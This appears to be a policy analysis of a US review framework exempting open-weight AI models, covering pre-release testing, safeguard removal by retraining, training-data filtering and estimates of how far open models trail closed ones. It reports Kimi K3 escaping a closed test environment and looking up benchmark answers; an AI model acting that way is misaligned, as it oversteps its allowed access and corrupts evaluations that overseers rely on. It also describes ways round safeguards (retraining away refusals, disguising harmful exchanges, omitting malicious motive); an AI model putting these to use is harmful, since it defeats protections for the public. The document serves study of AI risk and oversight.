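Many smaller labs don't feel that the exemption has spared them a burden. In the September letter calling for the framework's release, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations complained that the secrecy "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" (ARI, 2026). They said sharing a framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and enable regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules for their own benefit.

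Nolan reports that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what would happen if they did. Some worried, like the officials who later wanted to extend the review, that customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval. If so, exempt developers could lose more in sales than they save. So far this is only a fear, and Nolan doesn't report any lost sales.

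Reports differ on how many small companies the White House left out. Semafor reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. But *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August 4 meeting, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both can be true if the White House included a few small companies and excluded most. It included at least one open-weight developer, Nvidia, and left out companies without good connections in Washington, some of which make closed models.

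The secrecy does very little harm to a lab two years behind the frontier, which will never face the review, but it could do a lot of harm to a lab that is about to catch up. That lab's larger rivals know what sort of storage and logs the government expects and can prepare them in advance. The newcomer might find out only when its model is ready, and then have to wait while it sets them up. If the White House ends the exemption, open-weight developers near the frontier will be in the same position.

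The claim that secret rules favour incumbents is therefore plausible for companies near the threshold, although nobody outside the process can yet measure the advantage. This is an argument against the secrecy, whether or not open-weight models are exempt. ARI and the other signatories propose publishing everything except what must stay secret for national security. A small lab could then find out whether it is covered, whether it can volunteer and what it would have to prepare, and open-weight developers could still skip the 30 days.

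## What a review can change about a downloadable model

The exemption saves a developer up to 30 days of waiting. Whether the public loses anything depends on what reviewers could have done in that time. They can measure the model's abilities, test its safeguards, ask for fixes, warn defenders, and ask the developer to delay or cancel the release. Some of these steps work about as well on open-weight models as on closed ones, but others hardly work on open-weight models.

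### What each step does for closed and open models

A review can measure the ability of both open and closed models. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). For comparison, the assessment included results for American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers of a closed model never get that version, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets something very like it. So a test of raw ability is, if anything, more realistic for an open model.

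Safeguard tests are more useful for a closed model than for an open one. Testers look for ways past the filters and refusals, and the developer can then fix the weaknesses they find. For an open model, the same tests show how it will respond to people who use it unmodified, such as a hosting company's customers, but they show little about what it will do for someone willing to alter it.

Closed and open-weight models differ most in how developers can fix them. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had let CAISI and UK AISI attack early versions of the filters around its Claude models before putting them into use. The testers found a reusable way to disguise harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic redesigned the filters' architecture instead of patching only that flaw. This is good evidence that government testing before release can make a closed model safer.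 But Anthropic fixed a system-level safeguard, which any user could have left out if the company had published the weights. An open-weight developer has to make its fixes in the weights, by training the model to refuse more requests or by removing some of its abilities.

Warning defenders can help in both cases. Reviewers can tell software maintainers what kinds of flaw a model is good at finding, or the developer can give them early access. Anthropic gave selected users early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to the company's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). With an open model, this head start ends on the day of the upload, when attackers can download the same files.

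Delaying release also works for both open-weight and closed models, but only while the delay lasts. Afterwards, the developer of a closed model can still give customers access gradually and monitor what they do with it, whereas publishing weights gives everyone access at once.

Withholding the weights is the most reliable protection against the risks of an open-weight release, and the company can still offer the model as a service. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restrictions on frontier open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding whether to use them.

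### The objection that users can alter a model after it passes

The best argument for the exemption is that people can easily remove model-level safeguards, so reviewers might spend a month on one model while criminals use a version without them.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise earlier developers for estimating the harm from open-weight releases by how often the models refused unsafe requests, because this tests only the version the developer released. When they trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to stop refusing, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities.

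Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist this kind of tampering, mostly without success. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that at most several hundred steps of further training (rounds of adjustments to the weights) consistently undid existing safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

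Attackers can strip out a downloadable model's refusals, which is a strong objection to testing refusals but not to everything reviewers do. An attacker has no reason to remove a model's hacking skill, so if reviewers find that a model can break into a company network, the altered version very probably can too. Reviewers can still warn defenders or ask the developer not to release the weights.

The harder problem is that an attacker might add abilities to the model. The decision depends on the most an attacker could do with it, and testing the model as released gives a reviewer only a lower limit.

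### Testing the model as an attacker could retrain it

One way to estimate that upper limit is to modify the model as an attacker would. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It argued in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways someone could modify the model.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then played this attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods, and tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

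The model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on all but one of the company's internal biology tests, where it led by one point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The extra training made little difference in hacking. The model failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model was not at the High level in either field, and the company went ahead with the release.

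The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download, and concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what was possible in biology. They hadn't retrained the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was.

This answers the objection well for a model like gpt-oss. If the worst version that a well-funded attacker could make isn't very dangerous, it matters much less that people can remove the refusals. But the answer depends on how closely the test imitated such an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and so may have fallen short of what was possible. They also imitated an attacker in 2025, and the weights will still be available when training methods are better and computing is cheaper.

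Whoever runs such a test has to decide which attacker to imitate. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers would fix the description before they started, as medical researchers do when they register the plan of a trial. This would make it harder for a developer to look at the results and then choose an attacker against whom the model is safe.

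OpenAI ran this test with its own training system and people who knew the model, so a government might not be able to do the same in 30 days. Outside reviewers might manage a smaller version, or they could ask the developer to run the test and then check its assumptions and results. The second option is more practical, but it relies on the developer trying hard to show that its own product is dangerous.

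gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, but Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues. A retraining test can identify such a model, but the developer still has to withhold the weights or find a way to make the model less capable.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to keep a model from acquiring the dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained the models on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They used all the data for one model. For others, they first removed documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons.

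The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, removing about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version, used for the last stage, sent suspicious documents to a second program that kept the harmless ones. Even with this check, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. When the team tried to teach the models the missing material, they resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best existing protections could withstand. Training on unrelated text quickly undid those other protections but didn't weaken the effect of filtering.

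These are the most encouraging results so far for safeguards meant to keep working after a model is downloaded, but they come from small models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models tested. The tests also measured knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. The attack used in the tests was also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip per hour, while OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend ten thousand times that.

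Filtering also leaves a gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A second kind of protection helped, but no model withstood supplied information combined with further training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up the information may not need the model much, so the gap is probably less serious than it sounds.

Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as they would have expected with all the data.

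Moonshot has tried filtering a model's training to limit its hacking ability. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on October 23, 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything.

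The in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, while K3 had solved 33.3%.

Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Even without the security material, the released model more than doubled its predecessor's score, which suggests that most of the improvement came from getting better at programming in general. A developer can't leave out programming, as it can facts about pathogens, without ruining the product. So filtering may be least effective against hacking, the danger that American reviewers' benchmark measures.

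The result might have been better if Moonshot AI had filtered from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever hacking knowledge was already in K3.

The cut looks more useful by Moonshot's own standard. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test, V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7%. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score but the released version doesn't, so on this measure attackers gained little that they couldn't already download. This argument is only about marginal risk, and the released version's 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can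 alter.

These figures don't show how long the reduction would last, because Moonshot trained both versions itself. An attacker could try to train the lost skill back in, and a reviewer could measure how much work that takes by running a test like OpenAI's on a model like Moonshot's. Maier also suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison of models trained with and without filtering. But a bad result 30 days before release would leave the developer too little time to redo the training.

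### Offering the model as a service first

A developer can also put off publishing the weights while it offers the model through its own service. During that time outsiders can test the model, and the developer can still change it, restrict it or switch it off.

Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American testers' joint findings came out on July 23, four days before the deadline. The testers reported that K3 was well behind the leading closed models at hacking, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. They didn't mention any change Moonshot made as a result. Moonshot released the weights as promised, under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. It also published software for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI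 releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

So a government can assess an open-weight model before release, even when the developer is Chinese. This assessment was rather limited, however. The testers could run only some of their hacking tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, and they based their overall estimate on a single set of 41 tasks. AISI planned to compare K3 with closed models on its usual tests once the weights were public, too late for the results to affect the release. A formal review could avoid this by getting the weights, or something close to them, in advance.

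Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3. In mid-August, the model was still available only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI published the weights on August 28, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation prompted by the model's hacking skills, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

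The extra time didn't produce strong safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but the failure rate is high enough to matter anyway. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, 20 days after the weights were released. It was also late with the previous model, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on June 16 and CAISI finished testing on July 8.

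The weak safeguards may have done little harm so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but five and a half weeks is a short time, and investigators have no provider logs to help them connect an attack to a privately run copy.

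Z.AI's licence requires any organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to undergo a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This review could restore some system-level safeguards at the largest hosts, but it won't affect a criminal group that runs the model on its own computers.

The service period was also short in these cases. It lasted 11 days for K3. Moonshot allowed 12 for K3.1 Pro and announced the deadline for releasing the weights on the day it launched the service. A fixed date puts testers in a weak position because the developer has announced its decision before they report. Özcan and colleagues recommend instead that developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. If developers followed that rule, a bad test result on day seven would delay the release of the weights, and customers could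 keep using the hosted model in the meantime.

### Why nobody can repeat the review after release

Reviewers of an open-weight model can do the most good by measuring its abilities, preferably after trying to retrain it. They can then use the results to give defenders time to prepare or to persuade the developer to withhold the weights. This works only while the weights are still private.

Testers can keep evaluating a published model for as long as they like, often with better access than they had before release. But nobody can use what they learn to change the copies people already have. Testers can still warn defenders, though attackers will have the model by then.

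Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August, after its weights were due to be released, because it had escaped from a closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. If K3 had been a closed model, Moonshot could have retrained it and replaced it for every customer, but with downloadable weights it could do that only for people who used its own service.

This weakens the case for exempting open models in particular. If reviewers miss a flaw in a closed model, someone may find it after release and the developer can fix it then, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o. The developer of an open-weight model has fewer useful corrections to make, but has to make them before uploading the weights.

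## How far open-weight models trail the best closed models

The case for the exemption depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because reviewing an open-weight model can prevent less harm if the public has had closed models of the same ability for months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Other 2026 estimates range from two to ten months, largely because analysts choose different tests and count the months differently.

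### Reading a lag off a chart

To measure a lag, an analyst scores every model on a common scale and plots the scores against release dates. An open-weight model's lag is the time between the day its weights came out and the earlier date when a closed model first scored as high.

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 in data published that May by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it came out on November 18. Closed models had therefore passed K2.6's level five months before its release.

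The chart also shows the gap in points. When K2.6 came out, OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, about six points higher than K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost eight points, though the lag in months barely changed.

The lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. An analyst who reports the lag on release day will therefore get a smaller figure than one who averages it over the year.

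The measured lag also depends on which release date the analyst uses. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that the model had already beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. At the time, people could use the model only through a hosted service. Counting from that launch would shorten Raschka's lag from 64 days to 52. The later date is the right one for questions about the exemption, because nobody could download the model before then.

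### Putting models on one scale

To compare models released over several years, analysts combine many benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scored answers. Any single benchmark is too easy for the newest models or too hard for the oldest.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other. For example, GPT-5 scores 150 and the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.

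CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses item response theory, a method from the design of school and psychological tests. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI scales the scores so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task.

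CAISI's May 2026 evaluation gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

Both scales give each model a single score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at unfamiliar programming can score the same as one that is fairly good at both, even though the two would pose different risks.

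### The estimates side by side

For each day in a period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The time since that date is the lag, which Epoch averages over the period. CAISI takes a single open-weight model, finds a closed model with a similar score, and counts back to the closed model's release. It did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro and, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model in June.

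Several analysts have used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) started with 324 open-weight models and picked out the 23 that had beaten every earlier one. It then identified the first closed model to score as high as each of them on the company's Intelligence Index. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) did something similar for 18 of the company's measures. Raschka used the company's Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions.

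The research firm SemiAnalysis ran most of its tests itself. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed models that began each era. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate based on data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to the others.

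| Source | Period or date | Data | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, daily average | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, daily average | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | April 2026 | 16 benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| CAISI | June 2026 | 15 benchmarks | About 6 months for GLM-5.2 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
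| Dborin | June 2026 | 18 Artificial Analysis measures, averaged | Just under 5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Four tests of longer practical tasks | 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, 6 to match GPT-5.2 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Task lengths from METR | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

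Estimates of the gap also depend on whether developers can see the tests. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed models by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

Ergo is a better guide to the exemption's practical effect than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American review even without the exemption. Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on December 1, was the best American open-weight model. It matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

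### How one model can be two months behind and eight

According to yaroslavvb, DeepSeek V4 Pro came out 2.2 months after a closed model of equal ability, the smallest lag in that analysis. DeepSeek's own results also suggested a lag of about two months, but CAISI found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI's results for individual tests explain much of the difference. On competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On a public test of scientific reasoning, they scored 74% and 72%. But on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek's model scored 46% and Opus scored 63%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%.

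The questions or answers in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, so the model may partly remember the answers. Developers can also build practice tasks that closely resemble those in the benchmark, as Cloutier and colleagues note. The model then gets better at the benchmark, but perhaps not at much else. Epoch thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed-model developers, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

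GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. It scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, not far behind GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench it scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tuning might not explain all of the wider gap on PortBench, which may be a harder test that separates good models from very good ones. Public tests separate them poorly once most models score near the top. On CAISI's three sets of mathematics problems, for example, every model in the comparison, including GLM-5.2, scored at least 95%.

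The estimated lag also depends on the mix of tests. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it gave equal weight to five fields, including abstract reasoning, where the model did badly. The assessment of GLM-5.2 two months later didn't include that field. The drop in the estimated lag from eight months to six therefore may not mean that open-weight models were catching up, and on PortBench GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

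In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argues against averaging test results, because an average can hide one test on which a model did much worse. He expected open-weight models to stay closest in coding, where developers have plenty of public data and can check answers automatically. The lag can be longer in less popular subjects. In September, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months in October.

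Private tests can make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run a Chinese developer's model through another hosting company to keep the questions from the developer, and a faulty setup there can lower the model's score. CAISI reduced this risk by running DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of the developer's published results. Some closed developers may also have seen parts of supposedly private tests, which would raise their models' scores.

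Private tests are probably a better guide to misuse than public ones, because someone who wants to break into a particular company's network will give the model a problem it hasn't practised. Public test results are more useful for judging common tasks, such as ordinary programming, where practice on similar problems also helps with real work.

### Why eight points can mean four months

In September 2026 Epoch put the rise in the best ECI score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap it had measured in May is worth about seven months:

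*8 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 months = 6.9 months*

But Epoch measured a lag of four months for the same period.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats uncertainty. A model's score is an estimate, and K2.6's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it beat that model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

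The 5% rule resolves uncertainty in favor of open-weight models. K2.6's best estimate was lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. If the 5% rule counts the two as level, K2.6's lag is measured from December 11, when OpenAI released the slightly higher-scoring GPT-5.2. That shortens the lag on K2.6's release day from five months to a little over four. When Epoch instead required an open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

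The remaining difference of about one month is within the margin of error. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or about six to nine months at 14 points a year.

The annual rate also obscures how unevenly closed models improve. In May 2026, Epoch compared the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. In October 2025, it had compared a 7-point gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, released less than four months apart. Dividing the gap by an annual rate assumes steady improvement. Finding the first closed model to reach the open model's score avoids that assumption because it uses an actual release date.

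The point scale can also change. o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in Epoch's October 2025 data but less than three points below in the May 2026 data, although neither model had changed. The rise in the average gap from 7 points to 8 is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind.

Defenders who want a cautious estimate of how soon a downloadable model might match a given closed one can use four months. Six or seven months is a better guess at how long it usually takes.

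### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin fitted a straight line to it that reached zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka published figures that same day showing the best open-weight model 93 days behind. He used a different index from the same company, but open-weight models had not caught up with the leader on either one.

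Dborin had not taken the forecast very seriously. His average of the lag across all 18 measures was almost flat, at just under five months for the entire period. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures grew moderately. The 18 measures are not independent evidence, because they include the headline index and three narrower indexes that overlap with the others. But they do show that much of the headline trend came from coding.

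Cloutier and colleagues make the stronger claim that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, a bit over half as long, but GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is less than a third shorter than 8.5 months. Three eras are also very few to base a trend on. By the time an open-weight model matches the first model of an era, closed developers have usually released better ones.

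The trend also depends heavily on the starting point. The widest lag in yaroslavvb's analysis was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which was 130 days behind by Raschka's count. An analyst who starts with V3 will find that the lag has shrunk a lot, while one who starts with R1 will find much less change. The 17-benchmark comparison found that the lag was smallest around R1's release and had grown since.

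Raschka's release-day figures don't follow a steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

The evidence suggests that the lag has been roughly steady since early 2025, with large swings around each major release. Lambert similarly wrote in February 2026 that a gap of about six months was "holding steady", and he thought the most likely future gap was six to nine months. He works on open models himself, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate their lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was unusually close to the frontier, but a single release isn't enough to show that the lag is shrinking.

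The difference in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long.

Mozilla also estimates that open-weight models are doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin's line is a good reason not to rely on that projection.

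### The lag behind unreleased models

All of these estimates start from the day a company released a closed model, but the company had the model before then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also consider a case in which Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5.

If that date is right, Amazon's Ergo came out 289 days after Anthropic finished training Fable 5, whose score it matched, compared with 175 days after Fable 5's public release. The 289-day figure depends on a guess about February, and Anthropic may have improved the model before release. But the lag behind internal models has to be longer than the lag behind public ones, because a company has to build a model before it can sell it.

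Companies withhold some models or release them only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, so it lists unreleased models as one reason its figures may understate the gap.

The longer lag helps the developer and any defenders who get early access. A small company without that access has only the public lag to prepare, or less if it can't afford the closed model.

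The longer lag behind unreleased models doesn't lower the marginal risk of an open-weight release, because an attacker can't use a model that exists only inside Anthropic or OpenAI. An open-weight model that matched an unreleased one and beat everything on the market could add a great deal of risk, even if a closed developer had reached the same level months before.

Internal models could also affect which open-weight models the government reviews. If officials extend the framework to "frontier" open-weight models and compare each one with the closed models they have tested privately, the open-weight model will look further behind than it does on any public index and will be less likely to count as frontier.

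## The lag in dangerous capabilities

Reviewers look for dangerous abilities, which general scores don't reliably predict. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the closed frontier overall but only about four at hacking. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated a general lag of four months in early 2026 but a hacking lag of six to seven months in October. The public evidence is much better for hacking than for biology, the other main area where developers and governments worry about misuse.

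### AISI's tests of hacking skill

For its July 2026 study, AISI gave models tasks that each test a particular skill, such as attacking a website, figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code, or breaking weak encryption. It used 70 of its 96 tasks to allow comparison with earlier results. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security. Another 25 suit people with one to three years' experience in security, 19 suit people with three to ten years', and the hardest eight suit people with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

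GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, not just on the easy tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack by themselves. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't one of the best closed models at hacking.

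AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2's lag on two kinds of test, not a margin of error. DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind on the network. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The narrow tasks suggest that the lag has clearly shortened since then, but GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months on the network is still within the older range.

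AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble following a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The study couldn't show whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

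### Exploits, refusals and Kimi K3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a more specialised skill, writing exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Testers check for 16 signs of progress, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of these signs the model shows across all the flaws.

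GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 285 hard security puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests from CAISI, even when CAISI used publicly available jailbreaks. But it never refused to work on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require attack skills but don't state a malicious purpose. An attacker could get this kind of help by leaving out the motive, without altering the weights. Developers can't easily fix this with more refusal training, because security professionals do the same work for legitimate reasons.

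UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, again using ExploitBench and The Last Ones. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% this time. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

K3 trailed the leading American models by more than the scores show. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 didn't achieve it on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models averaged 20, so K3's 32% came entirely from intermediate steps.

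In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. K3 had therefore probably done less than half the work by step 17.

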